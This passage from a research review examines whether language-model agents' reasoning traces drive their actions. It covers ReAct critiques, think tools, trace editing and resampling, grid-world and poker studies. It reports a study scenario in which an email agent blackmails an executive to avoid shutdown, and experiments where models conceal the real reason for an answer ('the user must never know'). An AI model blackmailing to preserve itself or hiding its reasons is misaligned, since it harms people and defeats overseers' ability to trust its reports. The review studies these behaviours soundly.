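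Smaller models were poor at imitating the examples. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After these models were trained on 3,000 successful trajectories, ReAct became the best of the four.

### Editing the agent's thoughts

All of these comparisons change the prompt, but Yao and colleagues also describe one case in which a person edited the agent's thoughts during a game. In a failed ALFWorld attempt, the person deleted a false sentence from the thought at step 17 and added some hints to the thought at step 23. The agent continued from the edited text, took different actions and completed the task. Yao and colleagues present this as a way to correct an agent by editing a couple of thoughts instead of typing dozens of commands.

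The model always chose its most probable next token, so without the edits it should have failed the same way again. The edits therefore changed its actions, and this is an early example of intervening on an agent's trace.

But a single game shows only that this can happen. The hints gave the agent information from a person who had seen where it went wrong, and they might have worked just as well in a message from the user. Because the person made both edits, we can't tell whether deleting the false sentence would have been enough, or whether any change to the text would have led the agent to act differently. Later researchers have run such interventions on many decisions, with controls.

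### The critique: are the examples doing the work?

Verma and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld experiment in 2024 with newer models and altered the worked examples in several ways. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended this work to WebShop and added an act-only comparison. They conclude that performance depends much more on how similar the examples are to the task than on the placement or content of the thoughts.

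To test placement, they combined all the thoughts in an example into one plan at the start. To test content, they replaced each thought with a placebo, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Another version added two failed commands to each example, and another also explained why the commands had failed. Finally, they used examples from a different type of task. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games solved, out of 134 for the GPT-3.5 models and 60 for the others.

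| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Failed commands | Failures explained | Examples from a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47 | 44.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 50 | 36.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 60 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
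| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 53.3 | 30 | 6.6 |

The evidence on placement is fairly strong. All four OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came at the start, and Claude did worse by just four games out of 60. This makes sense in ALFWorld, where every task of a given type has the same steps and nothing changes unless the agent acts. A plan written at the start can't account for surprises, so the result may not carry over to less predictable environments.

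The placebo results are mixed. GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 did no worse with placebo thoughts, but Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%. That is a drop from 34 games to 18, or about three standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be chance. The older GPT-4's improvement, from 14 games to 22, is only about 1.6 standard errors. The one change that clearly exceeds chance is therefore the one that contradicts the headline claim. (The confidence intervals printed in the paper appear to assume 100 games for every model, which makes those for GPT-4 and Claude too narrow.)

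Other results in the paper suggest that content matters. When Bhambri and colleagues replaced the names of objects and places in the combined plan with phrases such as "the object" and "the desired location", all five models did worse than with the original plan, by between 3 and 13 points. The individual differences are small for samples of this size, but they all go in the same direction.

Writing thoughts sharply lowered the newer GPT-4's success, from 70% of the games to 26.7%. The harm from thoughts may also explain why the examples with failed commands worked so well, because the printed version of that prompt contains none. Compared with acting alone, adding the failed commands lowered the newer GPT-4's success from 70% to 60% but raised that of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude by 9 or 10 points.

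The critics' strongest evidence is the last column, where success almost disappears. But these prompts don't list the available commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. An agent that had to heat something saw two examples of moving an object, neither of which used the heating command. According to the paper's list of substitutions, the examples lacked a necessary command in five of the six task types. The agent may have failed in those cases because it didn't know the command, not because it couldn't reason.

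A separate test avoids this problem. Bhambri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and asked it to put two there. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%, even though the examples contained every command it needed. This is better evidence that the model was following its examples closely and could not extend them.

A test with synonyms is much less convincing. Bhambri and colleagues changed object names in the examples, such as "fridge" to "refrigerator", and GPT-3.5-Turbo's success fell to 1.6%. But automatically replacing "pen" also changed the command "open" to "oballpointpen", so the examples showed the agent a command that doesn't exist. The WebShop results also add little, because no model solved more than 9% of those tasks under any condition.

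Formatting alone could determine whether an agent succeeded. GPT-4o scored zero on every version of ALFWorld because the game couldn't parse the explanations it added to its commands. Claude needed an extra instruction to give only one action at a time, and the same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. These experiments therefore measure both how well a model plans and how well it copies a format.

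### What altered examples can show

In their critique, Bhambri and colleagues changed the examples in the prompt and did not directly change the thoughts that the agent writes during a task. However, they report that the models copied the examples closely enough to write no thoughts when the examples had none. An agent given placebo examples probably wrote the placebo sentence too, although the paper doesn't show any thoughts from that condition.

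The placebo test may therefore have changed both the advice in the examples and the agent's own text, and either change could explain the fall in Claude's success. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success did not fall, so it could do equally well without useful thoughts in its examples. But the thoughts it writes under an ordinary ReAct prompt could still change its actions, helping in some games and misleading it in others, with little effect on its overall success.

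One of the printed attempts shows how that could happen. An agent holding a pencil has to put it on a shelf. It writes that shelf 1 is empty, so it needs to find another shelf. It then rejects shelf 2 because there is a mug on it, and later decides to try the desk. With the thoughts moved to the start, the agent writes a single plan and succeeds. The bad thoughts may have caused the first attempt to fail, but the printed record leaves out the commands between them, so the agent may also have been making up reasons for why the game had rejected its commands.

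Bhambri and colleagues also found that after GPT-3.5-Instruct wrote a thought, its next command was invalid 40% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model can't act on its own thoughts. A direct test would keep the prompt fixed, edit a thought after the agent writes it, and compare the agent's next actions.

Thoughts may still be useful even though matching examples matter. When Bhambri and colleagues put the thoughts at the start and took both examples from a different task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. The agent needed relevant examples in this format too, but the drop is little evidence of what the thoughts contribute once the examples are relevant.

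### Thinking between tool calls

Recent agents usually write thoughts without worked examples, because their developers train them to reason. They act through tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something, such as search the web or change a booking. The practical choice is whether to let the model think again after each result.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025) describes a tool for Claude, the company's language model, that is a new form of ReAct's think command. Claude can call the tool, named "think", and pass it a piece of text, which the program adds to the log. Willison (2025) writes in *The "think" tool* that the tool "does nothing at all".

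Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent has to follow a company's rules. It compared four configurations of Claude, including one with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it starts to respond. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude scored 54% higher than the baseline on airline tasks when it had the tool and an optimized prompt. On SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, the improvement was 1.6%. The airline figure combines the effects of the tool and the prompt, and separating them would require giving Claude the prompt's advice without the tool.

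*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested a similar tool in agents that serve users and found no consistent benefit. It required five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to think before every step, which may be less useful than letting them think when a decision is difficult. Anthropic had recommended its tool for cases such as long chains of tool calls and detailed policies, not for simple requests. In December 2025, Anthropic began recommending extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved.

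*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a smaller but cleaner comparison on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. A group of agents with different roles solved 57.5% of the puzzles within two attempts. Without a think tool for one of the agents, the group solved 51.75%, at 32% lower cost. The confidence interval for this difference excludes zero. A single call to the model solved 15.5%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the system, such as dividing the work and running code to check the results. The experiment doesn't show whether the tool helped because of the extra tokens or because it gave the agent a private place to write.

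Reasoning can also improve one part of a task and harm another. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus with reasoning on and off as they controlled agents in simulated physical environments. With reasoning on, the models were better at perception and planning but worse at precise actions such as alignment and navigation. The paper's explanation is that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions, but an on-off comparison can't establish this.

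In some failures, the agent's thoughts appear to lead to the mistake. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which an agent succeeded without thinking and failed with it. In one, the agent did a calculation in its trace, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the code tool it needed. In another, it settled on a guess and searched for confirmation of it instead of searching for the answer. In a third, it reasoned that a document was probably inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. These are selected examples, and the runs with and without thinking may have differed for other reasons, but in each case the wrong action fits what the agent had just written.

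After each tool call, some systems keep the model's earlier thoughts in the prompt, while others keep only the tool results and let the model reason afresh. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the developer of those models, finds that keeping the thoughts improves performance, especially in long searches and software engineering. *DeepTool* (2026) also finds an improvement on all seven of its benchmarks, which it attributes to the model not having to reconstruct its partial conclusions from the tool results.

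Unlike the ReAct critique, these comparisons remove text that the agent itself wrote during the task, so they come closer to testing whether its thoughts affect later actions. But they remove the thoughts' content and the extra tokens together, so they can't separate the two effects. A model trained with its old thoughts always in the prompt may also do worse without them just because the prompt is unfamiliar.

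## Editing, injecting and resampling an agent's reasoning

The critics of ReAct changed the worked examples in an agent's prompt. Three recent studies changed a model's reasoning as the model wrote it, with different results. In *Project Ariadne*, contradicting a step usually left the answer unchanged. In the hint experiments described earlier, inserted text usually determined the answer. In *Thought Branches*, inserting sentences the model hadn't written had almost no effect on an agent's decisions, but replacements the model wrote itself could have a large effect.

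### Contradicting a step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, put questions about general knowledge, science and mathematics to an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent wrote a series of reasoning steps and then an answer. A critic model rewrote the first step so that it contradicted the original, and the agent continued from there, writing all the later steps again. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a\* on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of the answer to the edit is

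φ = 1 − S(a, a\*)

Khanzadeh counts a *violation* when the answers are nearly the same although the edit was a strong one:

V = 1 if S(a, a\*) > τ and the strength of the edit > λ; otherwise V = 0

The *violation density* ρ is the average of V, which is the share of edited traces in which the answer stayed the same. The paper gives no values for the thresholds τ and λ.

The overall violation density was 0.767, but it varied by subject: 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and only 20% for mathematics. In one science example, the agent had to start from the premise that people do not cause global warming, yet its final answer had a similarity of 0.97 to the original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that such traces are "reasoning theater" and that the model's stored knowledge determines the answer.

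The numbers are uncertain. The paper describes a set of 500 questions but attributes the overall figure to 30 traces, which would mean 23 violations. The rates for each subject cannot come from those 30 traces, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% needs at least another 12, or at least 35 in total.

The larger problem is that, as Khanzadeh reports, the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual view. In that case the answer didn't depend on the altered first step, but it may have depended on the steps that corrected it, which would make those steps more than theater. On general-knowledge questions, answers were more similar when traces were longer. Khanzadeh suggests this is because longer traces gave the model more chances to correct itself.

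The corrections don't prove that the trace mattered, either. GPT-4o learned what causes global warming in training, so it could have given the same answer without writing any reasoning. An experimenter could test this by stopping the agent immediately after the altered step and asking for an answer. If that answer were wrong but the answer after a full continuation were correct, the later steps would have made the difference.

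The low rate for mathematics fits the argument from task difficulty, since a model has to calculate an answer that it doesn't already know. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) finds a similar split by replacing a model's internal states instead of editing its text. The trace had almost no influence on the answer for many question-answering items, with a score near 0, but the score reached 0.56 on some logic problems. Khanzadeh's result for mathematics still needs a control, because the paper doesn't report how often the answer changes when the agent runs again with no edit.

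### Inserting an instruction

The hint experiments in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, by Hao, Chen, Emami and Ho, seem to show the opposite of *Project Ariadne*. The researchers asked the model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and used hints to tell it to leave out its usual choice, such as Einstein. Some hints gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. They then asked the model why it had left him out.

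The table shows how often the answer contained the usual item and how often the model acknowledged the hint, in percent. The first three columns of figures cover 45,000 answers.

| Model | Item listed, no hint | Item listed, plausible hint | Item listed, extreme hint | Plausible hint acknowledged | Extreme hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 43.6 | 26.4 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
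| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.2 | 1.0 |

The effect was also large in a smaller test with lists of three or eight items, where the hints lowered the share of answers with the usual item by 48 to 78 percentage points. A trace that only described a decision the model had already made could not have this effect.

But the hint is an explicit instruction about what the answer should contain, and ordinary reasoning steps rarely are. Hao and colleagues also put an instruction to avoid Abraham Lincoln in three places: the user's message, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the trace. DeepSeek-R1 left Lincoln off its list of presidents every time, but explained the omission differently. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model told the user that they had asked for the omission, and when it was in the trace,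 the model treated the omission as its own decision. This is a single example, but it suggests that the models may have followed the hints because they were instructions, regardless of where they appeared.

The acknowledgment rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues write that they asked the follow-up question when a model had left the item out, but they report 30,000 follow-up answers, which is the total number of samples with a hint. If they asked every time, the models often had to explain an omission that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of its answers after a plausible hint. Counting only the answers that omitted it would raise the model's acknowledgment rate from 35.3% to about 63%. For extreme hints, the same correction would raise the highest rate only from 17.9% to about 19%.

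The paper prints two conversations in which the system prompt tells DeepSeek-R1 that its reasoning is private and that the user can't see it without permission. If the main experiments used the same prompt, it may have made the model more likely to withhold its reasons. In one of these conversations, the trace refers back to the model's hatred of humanity and contains a plan for an academic-sounding excuse, along with the line "the user must never know". The reply hides the reason from the user, but it is visible in the trace.

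Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's internal states while it gave false explanations. These states correlated, at up to 0.56, with a direction associated with sycophancy, and the researchers take this as a sign that the concealment is systematic. They don't compare these states with those during truthful explanations, so the correlation might instead come from the model's polite tone.

### Resampling a sentence

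Both studies put words into the trace that the model had not chosen. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed a method that avoids this. To measure the importance of a sentence Sᵢ in a trace, they proceed as follows:

1. Keep everything before Sᵢ, delete the rest, and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence Tᵢ and runs to a final answer.
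2. Keep Sᵢ as well, and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, discard the continuations in which Tᵢ means roughly the same as Sᵢ. A program judges this by turning both sentences into vectors and comparing them.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

In symbols,

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL [ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A′ is the answer without the sentence, A is the answer with it, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. Suppose an agent chooses blackmail in 80% of the runs with a sentence and 40% of the runs without it. The importance is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

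Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, mattered more than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues call these sentences *thought anchors*. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, as the True-Thinking Score does, calculations mattered most.

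In one of the problems, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Suppose the model then proposes to check its answer by converting the number to decimal. If it has to answer at that point, it will probably still say 20, so the proposal looks useless, even though carrying it out may lead the model to 19. The conversion may also look unimportant under resampling, because once the model has proposed it, it will nearly always carry it out.

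### When a deleted idea comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues applied this method to an agent's decisions. Four reasoning models played Alex, an email assistant that a company plans to wipe at 5 pm. The emails show that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Alex can accept the shutdown, argue against it, or use the affair to blackmail Kyle. For each model, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times.

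To deal with deleted ideas that the agent writes again later, such as that the affair gives it leverage over Kyle, Macar and colleagues follow each idea through the trace. They resample from the deleted sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is close enough, they delete that sentence too and resample from its position. They repeat this until no close match appears. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its *resilience*. The final measure of importance uses only the runs in which the idea never returns:

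importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D_KL [ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Sentences that formed a plan stood out on this measure, whereas all types of sentence had looked about equally important on the simpler one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about two to four percentage points in a choice between two options with even odds. Inserting such statements also had almost no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalizations and that the decision comes from recognizing the leverage and making a plan.

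The result for plans is partly due to how it was measured, because a run that never contains anything like a plan to blackmail Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the agent to avoid the plan. The result for self-preservation is less open to this objection, because an agent could plan the blackmail without ever writing that it wants to survive. But removing a statement about survival leaves the threat of deletion in the emails, along with any unstated tendency to resist it. Macar and colleagues accept that their finding is not definitive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a role.

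### Why did outside edits fail?

The same study tested whether inserting a sentence into the agent's reasoning could keep the agent from blackmail or, in a related scenario, whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the current approach. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. For comparison, Macar and colleagues had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and picked those with the intended meaning.

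The outside sentences had effects close to zero. The resampled sentences had much larger effects and reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. According to Macar and colleagues, outside sentences often don't fit the context, so the model ignores or quickly overrides them.

An open model run this way has no record of who wrote a sentence. The probability of its next word depends only on the text so far, so a typed sentence has exactly the same effect as an identical sampled one. Any difference between the effects of typed and sampled sentences must come from their wording and how it fits the context, unless the experimenters also selected what came after the sentence. The paper's abstract describes selecting whole completions, while its methods section describes selecting replacement sentences. If the researchers kept the completions, some of the larger effect could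 come from choosing runs that were already less likely to end in blackmail.

The study's data also count against the idea that models simply ignore foreign text. The researchers classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion. The table gives percentages for the blackmail scenario and a separate test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: change of plan | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: change of plan |
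|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, outside sentences changed the agent's immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences more often than any other kind. Macar and colleagues also tried sentences built with access to the model's word probabilities, but these were still less effective than resampled ones. Neither a sentence's origin nor its probability is enough to predict its effect.

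The agent may change course briefly and then return to its original plan. Or the inserted sentences may change the plan without consistently moving it toward or away from blackmail. In one example, the agent is thinking about Kyle's passcode when the experimenters insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The agent then considers telling others about the affair to have Kyle removed. The researchers count this as a change of plan, but it doesn't make the agent any less willing to use the affair. A vague objection could produce many such changes and still leave the average rate of blackmail unchanged.

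### Noticing an edit and resisting it

The explanation that models notice and correct foreign text makes two claims, which other studies have tested separately. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the traces of four large open models. When the prompt didn't mention possible edits, the models detected them no better than chance. With a warning, they did only modestly better, and often failed to notice that the second half of a trace was missing. They were good at locating inserted steps that had nothing to do with the problem, finding them 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one benchmark. When the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the reasoning, detection fell well below chance.

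Models can return to their usual position without recognizing that anyone has changed the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they would choose indie or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently across seven rewordings, and inserted reasoning for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. When asked, it identified the text as foreign in about 35% of cases, and never made this claim about text that was its own. In a quarter of cases, it went back to its preference and still said that the inserted reasoning was its own. (The researchers put this reasoning in the visible reply, because they could not edit the model's private trace.)

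Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an edit and resisting it was only 0.08. An unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to call the text foreign, while a conflict with their preference mainly made them more likely to reject its conclusion. In longer agent records, detection sometimes depended on accidental clues. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in some messages.

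The agent therefore plausibly corrected the false step in many of the *Project Ariadne* runs where the answer didn't change, whether or not it detected the edit. A false first step about global warming conflicts with what GPT-4o would normally write, and the agent could return to its usual view later in the trace. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Khanzadeh's: one false step at the start seldom changes the answer to a factual question that the model can already answer. Resampling is little help here, because the model might never deny human-caused warming, however many times it is sampled.

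### What an effective edit has in common

Inserted text can override a strong habit. The models in the hint experiments normally listed the usual item more than 99% of the time, but they usually left it out when the inserted text included an instruction to do so. Leaving Einstein off a subjective list isn't a factual error, so the model has less to correct. The hint also specifies what the final answer must leave out, unlike a sentence such as "Let me consider a different approach." These differences could explain why injection works where other edits fail, but no study has varied them one at a time on the same questions.

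In another experiment from *Thought Branches*, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong option. Macar and colleagues chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's option. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for most of it.

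This helps answer a question that Turpin and colleagues left open, which is whether a hidden bias affects the answer through the trace. At least part of the effect did pass through the trace here, since the new prompt contained no hint. Macar and colleagues call this *nudged reasoning*. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with the hint, so the hint may work partly by making the model less likely to reconsider.

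Replacing an agent's whole reasoning trace can change what it does, even when the replacement comes from another situation. In simple games, an agent given the reasoning from a different decision often takes the action that went with that reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi changed which files an agent moved by swapping its reasoning between two versions of a task. The swapped text is as foreign to its new context as the borrowed sentences in the blackmail scenario, but it makes up the entire argument for an action, and the agent has little or no chance to argue against it before acting.

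Some robot-control models write a short piece of reasoning before they move, so experimenters can edit that reasoning and see whether the robot's physical actions change. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) swapped one of the things named in the instruction to such a model, which made the robot fail more often. Replacing the resulting reasoning with a correct version recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. When the instruction was correct and only the reasoning contained the swap, success fell by 20.8 points.

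A different robot model, DeepThinkVLA, gave almost the opposite result, although its developers had used reinforcement learning to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that the model completed 89% of its tasks with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. The test could have missed a true difference of up to about 10 points. Between 18.6% and 26.7% of the edited traces led to a different gripper command, but the changed commands brought the gripper no closer to the right object.

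## Grid worlds and poker: where reasoning and action come apart

Editing a trace can show whether its text affects an action, but not where an agent goes wrong when its trace is left alone. The agent may misread its situation, draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, or act against its own conclusion. To tell these failures apart, researchers need tasks in which they can calculate the right action, either exactly, as in a small maze, or approximately, as in poker.

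### The belief-action gap

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt shows the whole grid and states whether the agent holds the key, but omits earlier moves. The agent writes a reasoning trace and then moves left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 trajectories containing 3,194 decisions.

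The researchers used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its situation. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, their predictions give a probability q(s) for every possible state s of the game. To estimate the agent's preferences, the researchers looked for a value g for each state such that the agent's moves tended to lead to states with higher values.

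If T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s, the expected value of a move is

V(a) = Σₛ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

and the *belief-action gap* is

R = maxₐ′ V(a′) − V(a)

where a is the move the agent made and a′ ranges over all four moves. The gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move according to its own estimated beliefs and preferences. It can be zero even if those beliefs are wrong. In an invented example from the paper, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

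When the model had to choose a move straight from the prompt, the gap averaged 0.467. When it reasoned first, the gap averaged 0.268. The probes suggest that a clearer picture of the grid doesn't explain this drop. They identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it, and came within one square 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring the action closer to what the agent's beliefs recommend without making those beliefs more precise.

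The drop in precision may have a simpler cause. The probes read the last three tokens before the move, and at the end of a trace those tokens may mainly carry information about the chosen move. The model can still attend to the grid, so it hasn't necessarily lost information about its position.

The estimated preferences are a bigger weakness. They predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. If the estimated preferences fit the agent's behavior badly, its moves will look inconsistent with them. The researchers estimated preferences separately for the two conditions, so some of the fall in the gap could come from the better fit after reasoning.

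Other results give more direct evidence that the agent failed to use information it had. In a related experiment with a four-room grid, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to the best moves instead of the agent's own. It then predicted 96.0% of the best moves, compared with 45.4% of the agent's. The activations therefore contained enough information to choose well. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall but correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, though, and a direct question might bring out information the agent didn't use when it chose its move.

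### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues cut each trace at up to 80 points to find out when the agent made its choice. At each cut, they added text that forced an immediate answer and recorded the probability of each direction. They define commitment as the earliest cut after which the most probable direction never changes. Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the trace, after the most probable direction had changed an average of 6.0 times. In 753 of these decisions, the choice also appeared in words in the trace, typically hundreds of tokens after commitment.

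The half of the trace before commitment served a purpose. Without any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of only 0.34, little more than the 0.25 it would get if all four moves were equally likely. Over the last quarter of the trace, the average was 0.92. The model also spent most of the early text gathering information, with 68% of sentences describing the grid before commitment, compared with 29% afterward. It committed later in longer traces, 60% of the way through those in the longest quarter and 32% of the way through those in the shortest.

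In a smaller set of 46 decisions, the agent's preferred move changed from poor to optimal 182 times and from optimal to poor 161 times, so the changes were not a steady improvement. At each point, the researchers also asked the model six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Only 14 of 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong, so few changes followed from the agent correcting its view of its surroundings. The agent may have been revising something these questions didn't cover, such as its route.

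Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested more directly whether the early text matters. They again used gpt-oss-20b, but on AIME problems, and kept only traces that had substantially raised the model's confidence in its answer. Their *commitment boundary* is the sentence that produces the largest jump in that confidence. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and forced an answer there, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they altered the same share of the numbers after the boundary, it kept the answer in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

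This is good evidence that the content of the early text helps produce the answer. But the comparison is uneven, because the model had no later text to help it recover from the early errors, whereas the late errors followed an intact first part. Scalena and colleagues also call the steps after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning they have no effect. That seems too strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers.

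It is also harder to tell whether an agent has committed to a move while it is still reasoning than afterward. Even when the grid agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preferred move would change again. A program that stopped the reasoning at that point would sometimes stop it before the agent had settled on a move.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

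The forced answers show what the agent would do at each point, but not why. In the transplant experiment described earlier, the model's move usually followed the pasted reasoning. When the researchers pasted the first 90% of a trace from another decision, the model's top choice matched that trace 68.9% of the time. The match rate was 98.5% when the trace came from the same decision as the prompt, so the real grid still had some influence.

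Given only the first tenth of a foreign trace, the model assigned that trace's move a probability of about 0.6 or more. This is surprisingly high, since the first tenth of an ordinary trace led it to assign the trace's eventual move only about 0.35. The pairs in this experiment may have come from decisions that were unusually easy for the model.

Adding a single sentence could also redirect the agent. The sentence said that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. The model switched every time if it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. However, the model had to answer immediately, so it had no chance to correct the claim the way the agent in *Project Ariadne* often did.

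Editing the activations was much less effective. Okcu and colleagues edited those of the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's decision was. When they added a pattern of activations associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random pattern of the same size. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

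The amount of text each edit changes may partly explain the difference. A typical trace had about 1,500 tokens, so an edit to the last 12 leaves the rest for the model to read, while a pasted trace changes the whole argument. The probe also predicted how decided the model was, which is different from the move it preferred. The researchers had no edit known to work on this model to check their method against, so they conclude only that these edits gave little control and leave open whether the activations drive the decision.

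### Poker: from reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

Some researchers trace the problem to the step from reasoning to action, when an agent does something other than what it has just concluded it should do. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this a "knowing-doing gap" in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* In one of their games, Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten, reasoned that it should fold, and raised. The researchers had another model score 20 traces per agent for consistency between reasoning and action, and the agents' averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88 out of 2.

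Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, splits this gap into two steps: reasoning to conclusion (whether an agent's stated decision follows from its reasoning) and conclusion to action (whether the agent then does what it decided).

The agents played Texas Hold'em in a simulator that calculated a reference action for every decision by comparing equity with pot odds. *Equity* is the player's chance of winning, which the simulator estimated from 500 random deals. *Pot odds* are the cost of calling divided by the pot including that cost. If a player has to pay 10 chips to call and the pot holds 15, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40, so calling gains chips on average if the player wins more than 40% of the time. The reference action is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeds them by more than 0.05, and call otherwise.

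To measure whether the agents acted on their conclusions, Wang asked them to state their decision on a separate line before acting. For comparison, a program also searched for the decision in the ordinary text of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the action appeared to contradict the decision.

| Model | Decision on its own line | Decision inferred from the text |
|---|---|---|
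| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.0 | 33.3 |

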